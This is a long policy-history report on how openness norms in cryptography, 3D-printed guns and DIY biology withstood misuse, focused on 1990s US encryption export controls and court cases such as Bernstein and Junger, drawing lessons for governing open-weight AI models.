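# How openness norms survived misuse in cryptography, 3D printing and DIY biology, and what this implies for open AI models

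## Open communities, misuse, and how to judge self-governance

Cryptographers, people who make guns with 3D printers, and amateur biologists publish much of what they make. Each community has an openness norm, a shared expectation that members publish designs, code, methods or results for anyone to use. Each has also faced misuse of what it shared, or the fear of it. Companies that put artificial intelligence (AI) models online for download now face a similar problem, and people debating how to govern those models often cite older technologies. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He found no perfect analogue but drew lessons from all four.

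When people misuse something a community shares freely, does the community restrain itself, and does that restraint work? Self-governance here means rules that a community makes and enforces on its own members without being legally required to. Where misuse has stayed low, self-governance may be the reason, but a legislature, court, supplier or website owner may have limited the misuse instead.

### What each community shares

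Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Cryptographers share both their algorithms, the mathematical methods for scrambling data, and the code that carries them out. The same code can protect a bank transfer or hide a criminal's messages. Before the 1970s, as Vermeer recounts, encryption was almost entirely a government activity. Academics then invented public-key cryptography, which made strong encryption practical for many everyday uses, and by 1991 the encryption program PGP was circulating on the internet.

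People who print guns share design files, which are digital descriptions of objects that software converts into instructions for a 3D printer. A printed gun is a privately made firearm, or ghost gun, meaning a gun made by someone who is not a licensed manufacturer, usually without a serial number.

Do-it-yourself (DIY) biologists run experiments outside universities and companies, at home or in community labs, which are shared laboratories that people can join without a university or company post. For *Make your own laboratory*, Eireiner (2025) interviewed 23 of them in Britain, Germany and Canada. They exchange protocols (step-by-step laboratory procedures), knowledge and ideas online, and often buy equipment from online marketplaces. The word "amateur" understates their training, since 76 percent of respondents to a 2021 survey that Eireiner cites held or were studying for a degree in the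 natural sciences.

Biologists also need physical materials, which can't be downloaded. DNA synthesis is the chemical or enzymatic production of DNA with a chosen sequence. Most customers order the DNA from a commercial supplier, but a machine called a benchtop synthesizer can make it in the user's own laboratory. The worry in both cases is that someone will obtain a sequence of concern, a stretch of DNA or RNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin.

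A model's weights are the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. It need not be open source, a term that software developers normally reserve for releases with few restrictions on use. Meta, for example, released its Llama models with restrictive licences and without the training code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, describes a range of release options, from models that outsiders cannot access to models released with their weights, data and code.

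### Why nobody can take a release back

Files are easy to copy, and every copy works as well as the original, so after publication the author controls only one copy among many. When the designer of the Liberator, a 3D-printed pistol, posted its files in May 2013, more than 100,000 people downloaded them within a few days, according to Compact's *Cody Wilson's Deadly Gift*. Ordering a website to take files down doesn't remove the copies people already have.

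The same is true of model weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) wrote in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models come with "no undo button". A closed model runs on servers that its developer controls, so the developer can watch for abuse, fix a fault for every user at once, or withdraw the model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) explains that once users download an open-weight model, they can copy, modify, host and redistribute it where its developer can neither see nor influence them. They can also strip out its safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that there are thousands of open-weight text models that people have altered specifically to disable safeguards.

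Taking files down still has some effect. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, removing a model from hosting sites significantly hinders many casual wrongdoers, although a motivated person can find a copy elsewhere. The spread of the information is irreversible, but using it may still require something physical that is easier to withhold, such as a printer, a length of DNA or a powerful computer.

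That is why so much of the argument over open technology concerns chokepoints, which are suppliers, machines or services that most misuse must pass through and that can be made to block it. Vermeer notes that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons concentrated on fissile material, tests and delivery systems, because secrets could not be recovered once they leaked. He is less hopeful about AI if people can eventually build dangerous models on ordinary computing hardware, since there would be no obvious object left to control.

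### The mechanisms and who enforces them

Six mechanisms recur across the four fields.

| Mechanism | How it works | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Code of conduct | Members agree on what they will not make, publish or assist | The community, through its organisers or associations |
| Review before publication | A reviewer looks for dangerous content and can remove details or hold the work back | Authors, journals, preprint servers, AI developers |
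| Moderation by hosting sites | The site removes files or bars users who break its terms | The site's owners |
| Screening | A supplier checks an order, a file or a customer before supplying something that could be misused | Suppliers, voluntarily or under a legal duty |
| Blocking built into machines | A device or its software refuses certain jobs | Manufacturers, voluntarily or under a legal duty |
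| Export control | A sender must obtain a government licence before sending goods, software or technical knowledge to foreign countries or people | Governments, through licensing and prosecution |

Mainstream biology already has review before publication. Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, point to bioRxiv and medRxiv, two servers where scientists post papers before peer review and which screen submissions for biosecurity or health risks. Righetti and Boulanin also treat openness as a continuum. An author can cut the problematic details, release a work in stages, offer a version with reduced functions, or give access only to vetted researchers. Each option keeps some of the benefit of sharing, but several work only while the author has the only copy.

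Whether a mechanism counts as self-governance depends on who enforces it. A community lab that expels a reckless member is governing itself. A general-purpose website that deletes gun files is outside the gun designers' community, though a site that gun designers run for one another might be part of it. DNA suppliers that agree to screen orders are regulating their own industry, but the biologists who buy from them experience the screening as outside control.

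Only the state can impose export controls, but in the United States two legal doctrines limit how far they reach into open communities. Under the published-information exclusion, most technology that is already public falls outside US export control, so publishing something can itself remove it from the rules. The other doctrine concerns prior restraint, a government ban or licence requirement imposed on speech before it is published. If code or a design file counts as speech, requiring a licence to post it starts to look like prior restraint. The US government has invoked export law over encryption programs such as PGP and files for 3D-printed guns such as the Liberator, and in a 2026 order against the AI developer Anthropic.

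### Four tests of an effective rule

The OECD's *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015) offers a starting point for judging self-governance. Drawing on 23 case studies from consumer markets, it links success to the strength of the commitments, the share of the industry covered, how well participants comply, and the consequences if they don't. But it left out areas where self-regulation had failed, and most of its cases had not been independently evaluated. A stricter standard has to include evidence of results. It should also take into account when a rule was adopted, because a rule that follows a scandal may owe more to outside pressure than to the community's own values.

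One test of self-governance is whether the community adopted the rule before or after misuse. Nash examined environmental codes in US trade associations and found them only in industries that the public and government saw as lacking self-control, untrustworthy or inherently unsafe. Geneticists, by contrast, paused certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms in the early 1970s, before anyone had shown harm. About 140 people, most of them scientists, then met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to agree on the restrictions under which work could resume. A rule adopted after misuse can still work, but it is harder to credit to the community.

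Coverage is the share of the activity that the rule reaches. The OECD warns about free-riders, firms that stay outside a scheme but still benefit from the regulation it helps avoid. With dangerous technology, even a small gap in coverage matters, because if nine in ten suppliers check their customers, a dishonest buyer has a reason to look for the tenth. The Australian Treasury's *Industry environ. and market circumstances* lists a low risk of serious or widespread harm among the conditions that favour self-regulation, which counts against relying on it for weapons or pathogens.

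The third question is what happens to people who break the rule. Open communities have few ways to punish them, since a person who never needed membership loses little by being expelled. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first babies born from gene-edited embryos, having defied Chinese regulations and other scientists' public warnings. Some researchers had known about his work and did not stop him. The state sentenced him to three years in prison. The Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* similarly concludes that effective programmes among companies rely on pressure from outside groups or the threat of regulation, together with impartial checks on compliance.

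The hardest test is whether a code has a measured effect on harm, and the chemical industry's Responsible Care code shows why the other three tests cannot replace it. US chemical manufacturers created the code in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, so it came late. Coverage was good because the trade association required all of its roughly 180 member firms, which produced most of the industry's output, to adopt the code. Consequences were weak. Members graded their own progress, and the association had expelled nobody for falling short when King and Lenox examined the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.

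Over the period King and Lenox studied, the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly 50 percent, but members improved no faster than non-members. The overall decline alone therefore doesn't show that the code worked. In some of their calculations members improved more slowly, but that difference was not statistically significant once they controlled for fixed differences between firms. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, later followed 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and corrected for the kind of firm that chooses to join. They also found no average reduction attributable to membership, and in several versions of the analysis members' toxicity-weighted air pollution, relative to plant size, was 7 to 9 percent higher.

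The verdict depends on which harm is measured, however. Over the same years, participation in Responsible Care cut accidents at members' plants by an estimated 69 percent. So a code without penalties can do some good, and a test of effectiveness has to name the harm in advance. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear power industry's self-regulation, which had a reputation for reducing the risk of accidents. There, a small group of companies inspected one another, backed by a government regulator ready to act on what they found.

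### Survival, harm and credit

It is easy to confuse the claims that a community's openness norm survived, that openness was harmless, and that the community governed itself. The norm has survived if members still publish and newcomers still expect them to. That can happen while people are hurt. It can also happen without any self-restraint, because courts protect publication, businesses come to depend on it, or nobody finds a way to stop the copying.

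Policy analysts usually judge harm by marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools and information. A published gun file adds less risk where shops sell guns freely than where they do not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that a series of releases, each with an acceptable marginal risk, can add up to a large increase in total risk. A community can therefore be right to defend each release even though the releases together make the world more dangerous.

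Two problems limit what we can learn about self-governance from the historical record. First, laws and norms often changed together. According to Vermeer, the restrictions agreed at Asilomar entered US research guidelines in the same year, so later good behaviour could reflect the scientists' consensus, the guidelines, or both. Second, researchers may have no comparison group. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in concentrated industries nearly every firm tends to adopt a code at once, which makes its effect difficult to identify. In the chemical industry, researchers could compare members of the industry association with the many firms that never joined, but open communities keep no membership roll that would allow such a comparison.

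The other problem is that little serious misuse in a field doesn't show that its norms prevented any. Suppose that, without a code, serious incidents would occur at random, on average once in twenty years. Ten years would still pass without one about 60 percent of the time. A community that adopted a code at the start of those ten years would be tempted to credit the code, and critics could say with equal justification that the danger had never been real. Özcan and colleagues likewise argue that the absence of catastrophic misuse of open-weight models so far is not evidence of safety. Records of refused orders, removed files and expelled members are more informative than a clean history, because they at least show that rules were enforced against people who wanted to break them.

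## US export controls on encryption, 1991 to 2000

Cryptographers were the first of the three communities to defend their openness norm in court. In the early 1990s US law treated encryption programs as munitions, so an author needed a government licence to send one abroad. By 2000 anyone in the United States could post encryption code on a public website after sending the government an email. But the government kept its legal authority over the code, and the courts never settled whether the new rules were constitutional.

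### How encryption became a munition

In 1954, when governments were almost the only users of encryption, the United States added it to the Munitions List, the State Department's register of military goods that need an export licence. Encryption stayed on the list as civilian demand grew. Banks wanted encryption for wire transfers by the 1960s, and in the 1970s the government introduced a civilian cipher, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which made commercial use common.

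The list defined encryption by what it could do. Judge Richey recorded in *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996) that the entry covered software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information", a description that fitted both hobbyist and military programs. Officials told the courts that the spread of encryption products would make it harder for US intelligence agencies to intercept foreign communications.

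An author who was unsure whether the US Munitions List covered a program could ask the State Department for a ruling. If officials decided that it did, the author needed a licence to export the program, and the Arms Export Control Act barred courts from reviewing the classification. The department's rules exempted information in the public domain, but officials read the exemption as covering only "technical data" and argued that it didn't apply to cryptographic software, which the list named separately. They therefore required a licence to export a working program even if it had already been published, though an article about the same cipher could be exported freely.

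### PGP and the printed book

Phil Zimmermann, a software developer, released the encryption program PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) in 1991, free and with its source code. Other people put copies on the internet, and PGP soon spread abroad. In 1993 federal investigators began investigating whether this amounted to exporting a munition without a licence. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging Zimmermann or explaining their decision, so no court ruled on whether he had broken the law.

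An investigation can deter people even if it never leads to a trial. In a later lawsuit, the computer scientist Daniel Bernstein submitted statements from Zimmermann and two others, which Judge Fletcher summarised in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). The State Department had found one of the two others in violation of the rules for posting an encryption program online. The other, the law professor Peter Junger, had censored his own publications for fear of breaking the rules.

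In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, in type that a scanner could read easily. The government did not control the export of printed books, so the code could legally leave the country on paper. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of pages of a later version and turned them back into a working program. The restriction on exporting the software looked odd once foreigners could get around it by scanning or typing in the printed code.

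### Karn and Bernstein against the State Department

Phil Karn, a network engineer, wanted the State Department to confirm in writing that it treated printed source code differently from the same code on disk. In February 1994 he asked it to classify *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that included source code for several strong ciphers. Within three weeks officials replied that the book was outside their jurisdiction. Karn then asked about a diskette holding the same code, and they classified it as a defence article. Two internal appeals took until June 1995 and changed nothing. Karn describes the dispute in *The Applied Cryptography Case*.

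Karn sued and lost. In March 1996 Judge Richey assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment's protection of free speech extends to source code. He then applied the Supreme Court's test from a case about burning draft cards. Under that test, a rule that restricts speech only incidentally is constitutional if it lies within the government's powers, serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and restricts speech no more than necessary. Richey found that the export rule passed because officials objected to the diskette's usefulness for encrypting messages, not to any idea in it.

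Karn had also argued that the same ciphers were already available abroad, so exporting one more diskette added no marginal risk. Richey declined to consider this argument because he held that the President had made a foreign policy judgement which courts should not examine. Richey accepted that the book and the diskette differed in practice, since Karn conceded that using the printed code took more time and effort. In January 1997 the D.C. Circuit, in *Karn v. Department of State*, sent the case back because a different department had taken over the rules.

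Bernstein's case began when, as a graduate student at Berkeley, he noticed that the government controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn any input into a short output that nobody can feasibly reverse. To challenge this distinction, he wrote Snuffle, a program of less than four printed pages that turned any such function into an encryption system. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he could publish the code, which left out the hash function and so could not encrypt anything by itself. By Fletcher's account, officials replied that he needed a licence for the code, for a set of English instructions and for his academic paper. They withdrew the claim about the paper in June 1995, after he had sued.

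Judge Marilyn Hall Patel, of the federal district court in San Francisco, ruled in April 1996 that source code is speech. On 9 December that year she held that the State Department's licensing of encryption software was an unlawful prior restraint, but President Clinton had ordered the controls moved to the Commerce Department three weeks earlier.

### Executive Order 13026

Clinton's *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996), also known as Executive Order 13026, set the terms for transferring non-military encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Commerce handles goods with both civilian and military uses, and its rules were usually less strict. They excluded most software that was already public, and they let exporters argue that foreigners could buy the same thing elsewhere. Clinton denied encryption both advantages. He determined that exports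 could harm national security even where comparable foreign products existed. He also determined that officials must control encryption software because of its "functional capacity" and not because of any information it might convey, which seems to respond to Patel's April ruling.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration put the order into effect on 30 December. *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) kept encryption software under control "even when publicly available", which is the origin of the special treatment of encryption code under the published-information exclusion. Printed source code stayed exempt, but the bureau reserved the option to control print that a machine could scan. Posting code on the internet counted as an export unless the author took adequate precautions against transfers abroad.

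Patel struck down these rules too, in August 1997. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (1997) called the bureau's note on books and diskettes "intriguing if somewhat baffling". The ruling had little practical effect. According to the Department of Justice's *Judge Stays Order in Encryption Case* (1997), Patel suspended her order within days and said she would limit it to Bernstein and his program during any appeal.

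### What the key-length limits meant

The new rules sorted products by key length. Mass-market software with 40-bit keys could qualify for export after a review that might take seven days. For two years, companies could also export products with 56-bit keys, the length DES uses, if they promised to develop products that let officials recover the plain text. Most stronger products without such a feature needed case-by-case approval.

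A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each added bit doubles the work of trying them all. Going from 40 to 56 bits multiplies the work by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that supported Bernstein's lawsuit, built a machine to show how little protection even 56 bits gave. Its book *Cracking DES* (1998) describes a design with 1,536 custom chips. Each chip held 24 search units, and each unit tried 2.5 million keys a second, so the whole machine tried about 92 billion. EFF put the cost at under $250,000. In July 1998 the machine won a public contest by finding a DES key in 56 hours, after trying about a quarter of the possible keys.

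| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try every key at 90 billion a second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 9.3 days |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 6.5 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ years |

On average, an attacker would find the key halfway through the search, so the expected times are about half those in the table. The machine worked only on DES, and searches on other ciphers would run at different speeds, but the differences in the table are far too large for that to matter. A machine a billion times faster would still need about 120 billion years to try every 128-bit key. The export limits therefore separated ciphers that a well-funded organisation could break by brute force from those that nobody could.

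In September 1998, two months after the contest, the White House relaxed the limits. According to *Administration Updates Encryption Policy* (1998), exporters of 56-bit products no longer had to plan for key recovery, and some industries could receive encryption of any strength. For many other foreign customers, the easier terms covered nothing stronger than the 56-bit cipher that EFF had just broken in public.

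### Two appeal courts on code as speech

In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld Patel's ruling by two votes to one. Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code much as mathematicians use equations, to express ideas precisely and let colleagues test them. The government had argued that code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a computer directly. Fletcher answered that a computer cannot run source code until a program called a compiler translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that machines execute. She added that if any functional aspect were enough to remove First Amendment protection, the government could one day require licenses for spoken commands to a computer.

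That established only that the rules affected speech. They failed because of how the licensing worked. Officials could refuse a licence whenever an export seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, with no narrower standard. They had 90 days to decide or refer an application to the President, but no deadline applied after a referral. Applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. Fletcher stressed that her holding was narrow. She did not say that all software is expressive, and she offered no opinion on object code, the form in which most people receive their programs. Her reasoning leaves open whether a licensing scheme with clear criteria, firm deadlines and a right of appeal could survive.

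Judge Nelson dissented. He accepted that academics sometimes use source code to explain ideas, but thought that the overwhelming majority of people who receive encryption code only want to keep messages secret. He thought Bernstein could challenge the rules as applied to his own work but could not have them struck down for everyone. Judge Bright, who voted with Fletcher, acknowledged the force of this view and suggested that the Supreme Court might want to take the case, which it never did. On 30 September 1999, Chief Judge Hug ordered a rehearing before a larger panel and withdrew Fletcher's opinion (*Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice*, 1999).

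Junger's case produced the ruling that lasted. He taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University and wanted to put encryption programs on his website. In 1997 Commerce told him that four of his five programs needed a licence. It said a printed chapter of his textbook did not need one, but an electronic copy would if it contained controlled code. The district court sided with the government, reasoning that most people export encryption code to transfer a function rather than to communicate an idea.

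The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeal court for Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, reversed that decision in April 2000. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), Chief Judge Martin held that the First Amendment protects source code. He compared code to a musical score, which most of the public cannot read but musicians use to communicate. The code's function would matter later, when a court decided whether the government had good enough reasons to regulate it. The government would then have to show that the harms were real and that its rule would reduce them directly. Martin sent the question of whether national security justified the encryption rules back to the lower court, because the government had changed the rules during the appeal.

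*The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003) describes *Junger* as the leading case on cryptography rights, although its author initially doubted that bringing the case was wise. Gun designers and AI developers therefore later inherited a fairly modest doctrine, under which source code counts as speech but the government may still regulate it for a sufficiently strong and well-supported reason.

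### The January 2000 rule

The change that Martin mentioned took effect on 14 January 2000. After a technical review, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let companies export encryption of any key length to non-government customers in all but seven countries, which the United States accused of supporting terrorism. Companies could also export widely available retail products to foreign governments. Mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits needed no licence once the bureau had reviewed them.

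Public source code needed no review if its author charged no fee or royalty for commercial products built from it. The author only had to send the bureau a copy or the internet location by the time of publication. Authors could do this by email, and the bureau estimated that it would take five minutes. They did not have to screen the people who downloaded the code. They still could not knowingly send it to the seven countries, but posting it where anyone could download it did not count as knowingly sending it there.

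Legally, this was a licence exception. The bureau kept encryption software subject to its rules even after publication, but gave authors standing permission to export it. Publication alone freed most other software from the rules, whereas encryption authors also had to notify the government. This took only one email, but the bureau could still withdraw the permission by amending a regulation.

The rule ended the lawsuits without a final judgment on whether it was valid. Karn agreed to let the court dismiss his case as moot, and wrote in *The Applied Cryptography Case* that for practical purposes he "got everything I wanted". Bernstein continued his suit, and at a hearing in October 2002 a government lawyer said that officials did not want researchers to email them every time they changed an algorithm. According to Bernstein's *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (2003), Patel dismissed the case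 on the basis of such assurances and told him he could return if the government made a concrete threat to enforce the rules against him.

### The lasting cost of export-grade ciphers

While the limits were in force, software companies often made two versions of a product. Netscape sold a web browser with 128-bit keys in the United States and an international edition with 40-bit keys. The strong version was hard enough to get that most users, including Americans, ended up with the weak one. The international edition also used 512-bit public keys to set up connections, while the domestic edition typically used at least 1,024 bits. The table above omits public keys of this kind because an attacker breaks them by solving a mathematical problem, such as factoring a large number, rather than by trying every value. Researchers factored a 512-bit number of this type in 1999.

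Web servers had to work with both kinds of browser, so their software supported the weak "export-grade" options. Many operators left those options on long after the law stopped requiring them. In 2015 two groups of researchers showed that flaws in widely used software, or in the encryption protocol itself, could let an attacker who controlled part of the network weaken some modern connections to export-grade strength.

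*A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche et al., 2015) described the first weakness, FREAK. Internet-wide scans at the time of its disclosure found that about 26 percent of servers offering encrypted web pages still accepted export-grade RSA keys, as did about 37 percent of those with certificates that browsers trusted. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian et al., 2015) reported the second, Logjam, which affected a different method of agreeing on keys. Among the million most popular websites, 8.4 percent of those offering encryption supported the export-grade version of this method. Many of them shared the same mathematical values, so the researchers could reuse one large computation to compromise connections to about 7 percent of the sites offering encryption.

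These figures measure exposure, not how many people lost data. The export rules were also not the only cause. FREAK depended on programming errors, and operators had had fifteen years to switch off the old options. But no one would have built those options without the export limits. The limits were meant to weaken foreigners' encryption, but they left Americans' connections weaker too, long after the government had abandoned the policy.

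### Why the government gave way

The change surprised people at the time. In July 1999, Attorney General Janet Reno was still warning Congress about the dangers of encryption (McCullagh, *Decoding the Crypto Policy Change*, 1999), yet in September she endorsed freer exports. The four common explanations are that the courts forced the change, that foreign products made the controls pointless, that industry lobbied successfully, and that online commerce needed strong encryption.

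The argument that the courts brought about the change rests partly on timing. The White House announced its new policy four months after Fletcher's ruling, and the Bernstein rehearing was pending when the January rule appeared. But Fletcher's ruling never took effect, and the government had won in the district courts against both Karn and Junger. It had also begun to relax the limits in 1996 and again in 1998, before any appeals court had ruled against it. The lawsuits would explain one part of the new policy well. In September the White House had said that products would need a technical review before going on sale, but the January rule exempted public source code, which was what Bernstein and Junger were suing over. The bureau's stated reason was different, that it wanted to take account of "open source" development, and both motives may have played a part.

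Foreign availability failed as a legal argument. Richey refused to consider it, and under Clinton's order officials did not have to act on it. It mattered more as a commercial complaint, because American companies could lose sales to foreign rivals that faced looser rules. In the January rule, the bureau acknowledged companies' worries about a possible European Union free-trade scheme for encryption and promised that US exporters would not be at a disadvantage. When the government relaxed the rules again that July, the White House's *Administration Updates Encryption Export Policy* (2000) gave US industry's competitiveness as the reason.

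Official statements on encryption exports cited commerce from the start. Clinton's 1996 memorandum in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* mentioned the importance of the encryption market to the US economy. The 1998 changes followed months of talks with industry, police and privacy groups, and favoured industries including finance, health care and electronic commerce. The White House's *Administration Announces New Approach to Encryption* (1999) lists promoting electronic commerce first among the policy's aims. Governments rarely announce that they are giving in to lobbyists or expect to lose in court, so such statements are weak evidence of motive. But the trade publication CIOL reported that outside observers attributed the 1999 change to similar pressures, including the May court ruling, several bills moving through Congress, and industry lobbying that threatened to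 hurt the Democrats in the 2000 election.

Commercial pressure, backed by the threat of legislation, is the best-supported explanation for why the government freed encryption products. Foreign competition made that pressure harder to resist. The lawsuits probably did more for people who shared code for free, who had no sales to lose and few lobbyists. Self-governance explains little of the outcome. The openness norm survived because cryptographers kept publishing and suing, and because companies with much more money also wanted the controls removed.

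### Controls that remain today

The Commerce Department still regulates encryption exports, through an office now called the Bureau of Industry and Security. Companies can export most commercial products without an individual licence, but some must submit a product for review beforehand or report their exports afterwards. Certain products, including some high-capacity network equipment, still need a licence for some foreign government customers. Exports to embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea face much tighter limits, and the State Department still licenses encryption designed for military use.

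In March 2021, the bureau stopped requiring authors to notify it about published source code that uses standard cryptography. They must still notify it about code that uses "non-standard" cryptography, which broadly means methods that are neither published nor approved by a recognised standards body.

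## Restraint among cryptographers, and criminal use of encryption

A decade before the export lawsuits, American cryptographers agreed, on a trial basis, to let the government read their papers before publication. The arrangement grew out of a quarrel with the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's own.

### Voluntary review by the NSA

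In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) was about to hold a symposium with several papers on powerful new encryption methods. A member named Joseph Meyer wrote to warn that presenting them could lead to prosecution under the arms export law. He gave only his home address but turned out to work for the NSA. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) recounts that the IEEE went ahead, although professors presented some of their graduate students' papers so that the universities would back them legally. The government took no action. The NSA's director denied trying to suppress the research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) also treats the warning as unofficial.

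Other pressure came from the government. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor there. Six months later the Patent Office ordered Davida to keep the device's principles secret or face two years in prison and a $10,000 fine, without giving reasons or an end date. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. Officials withdrew both orders in 1978, after protests.

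The NSA also tried to influence research funding. In 1980 it told the National Science Foundation that publishing the likely results of two proposed projects, by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, would seriously harm national security. The foundation funded both anyway, but Adleman had to let the foundation review any potentially classifiable results, which could delay publication by up to 60 days. Rivest's employer, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objected to the review clause as unnecessary because it already sent its cryptography results to the NSA at the same time as to other experts.

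The American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 to find a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy the NSA needed.

In 1981 the group recommended a voluntary trial. The NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when submitting them to a journal. It would return the manuscripts promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes, cuts or delays it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a five-member committee, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Authors and journals remained free to ignore the outcome.

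Davida was the only member of the group to dissent. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems. He also feared that a voluntary scheme would be a first step towards a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as evidence that controls were necessary.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers, according to Wallerstein. That was a substantial number for a field that published fewer than 100 a year. The agency saw security implications in only two, and it settled both cases with the authors. Perhaps very little cryptographic research was dangerous, or perhaps researchers with sensitive results did not submit them. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through. The review scheme began after official threats but before anyone had misused the research, and authors who ignored it faced no penalty.

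The practice faded during the 1980s, probably because the field outgrew it. Wallerstein had thought review was workable because cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and one government agency that understood their work. Cryptographers now post more than 2,000 papers a year on the field's main preprint server, and many of them live outside the United States. Review could also fail easily. In 1989, the NSA asked Xerox to hold back a paper on fast software ciphers by Ralph Merkle, a Xerox employee. Xerox did so, but a reviewer passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

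### Open scrutiny and private warnings

The norm that took hold instead dates from 1883, when the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Publishing the method of such a cipher doesn't weaken it, and gives other experts a chance to find mistakes before an enemy does. Standards bodies adopted this approach. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wanted a successor to DES, it invited public entries and asked cryptographers everywhere to attack them. It received 15 acceptable designs in 1998. Rivals broke one, Deutsche Telekom's Magenta, at the conference where its designers presented it. In 2000 NIST chose a Belgian design, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES).

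NIST used the same method to choose post-quantum encryption, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. One candidate, SIKE, survived several years of review before two Belgian researchers broke a version of it in 2022, in about an hour on a single processor core. In July 2026 an AI model helped find a weakness in HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes the attack, which significantly weakens the scheme, and an improved attack on a reduced version of AES. Neither attack affected systems in use, and Anthropic published both.

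Other experts still have to check such results. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, explained in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that anyone can run code for a complete attack, such as the one on a weaker version of HAWK, and see whether it recovers keys. An attack that only speeds up the search is much harder to verify. A computer-checked proof helps, but experts must confirm that the theorem describes the right problem. Green was nonetheless optimistic. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he wrote that AI had become good at breaking ciphers at an ideal time, while new standards were still under review.

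A fault found through open scrutiny may still go unfixed. In 2007 two Microsoft cryptographers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that whoever had chosen the constants in Dual EC, a random-number generator in a NIST standard, could hold a secret key for predicting its output. The NSA had promoted the design. NIST did not advise against using it until September 2013, after leaked NSA documents had renewed suspicion.

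A flaw in a product that people already use calls for more caution, because publication also informs attackers. The usual practice is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder privately tells whoever can fix the flaw, allows time for a repair and then publishes. In early 2017 Czech researchers told the chipmaker Infineon that its chips generated weak encryption keys, and waited about eight months before going public. The Estonian government, which had used the chips in about 760,000 identity cards, suspended the cards' certificates that November and replaced them through updates.

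The deadline to publish gives vendors a reason to act, but finders and vendors often disagree about how much time it should allow. In 2013 Volkswagen persuaded an English court to stop researchers from publishing a weakness in the chips of its car keys. About nine months earlier, the researchers had warned the chip's manufacturer. Their paper appeared in 2015 with one sentence removed.

Coordinated disclosure is a form of self-governance, because researchers follow it although no law requires them to, and they can lose colleagues' respect if they don't. But it applies only to flaws, and cryptographers have no comparable norm about who may use a sound cipher. They could not enforce such a norm after publishing the cipher.

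### Clipper and guaranteed police access

Governments tried to fill that gap by building police access into encryption. On 16 April 1993 the White House announced what ACM (1994) describes as a voluntary programme to make telephone calls more secure while meeting the needs of law enforcement. It relied on key escrow, in which a third party stores a copy of the user's key and releases it to police who have legal authority. The programme used a telephone encryption chip known as Clipper.

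Each Clipper chip had its own identity number and permanent key. The government split that key into two parts and gave one to each of two federal agencies, so that neither could use it alone. When a call began, the two phones agreed on a temporary key to encrypt it. The chip also sent an access field containing its identity number and a copy of the temporary key encrypted under its permanent key. Police who had tapped the line with a court order would read the identity number, obtain both parts of the permanent key from the agencies, and use them to recover the temporary key and decrypt the conversation.

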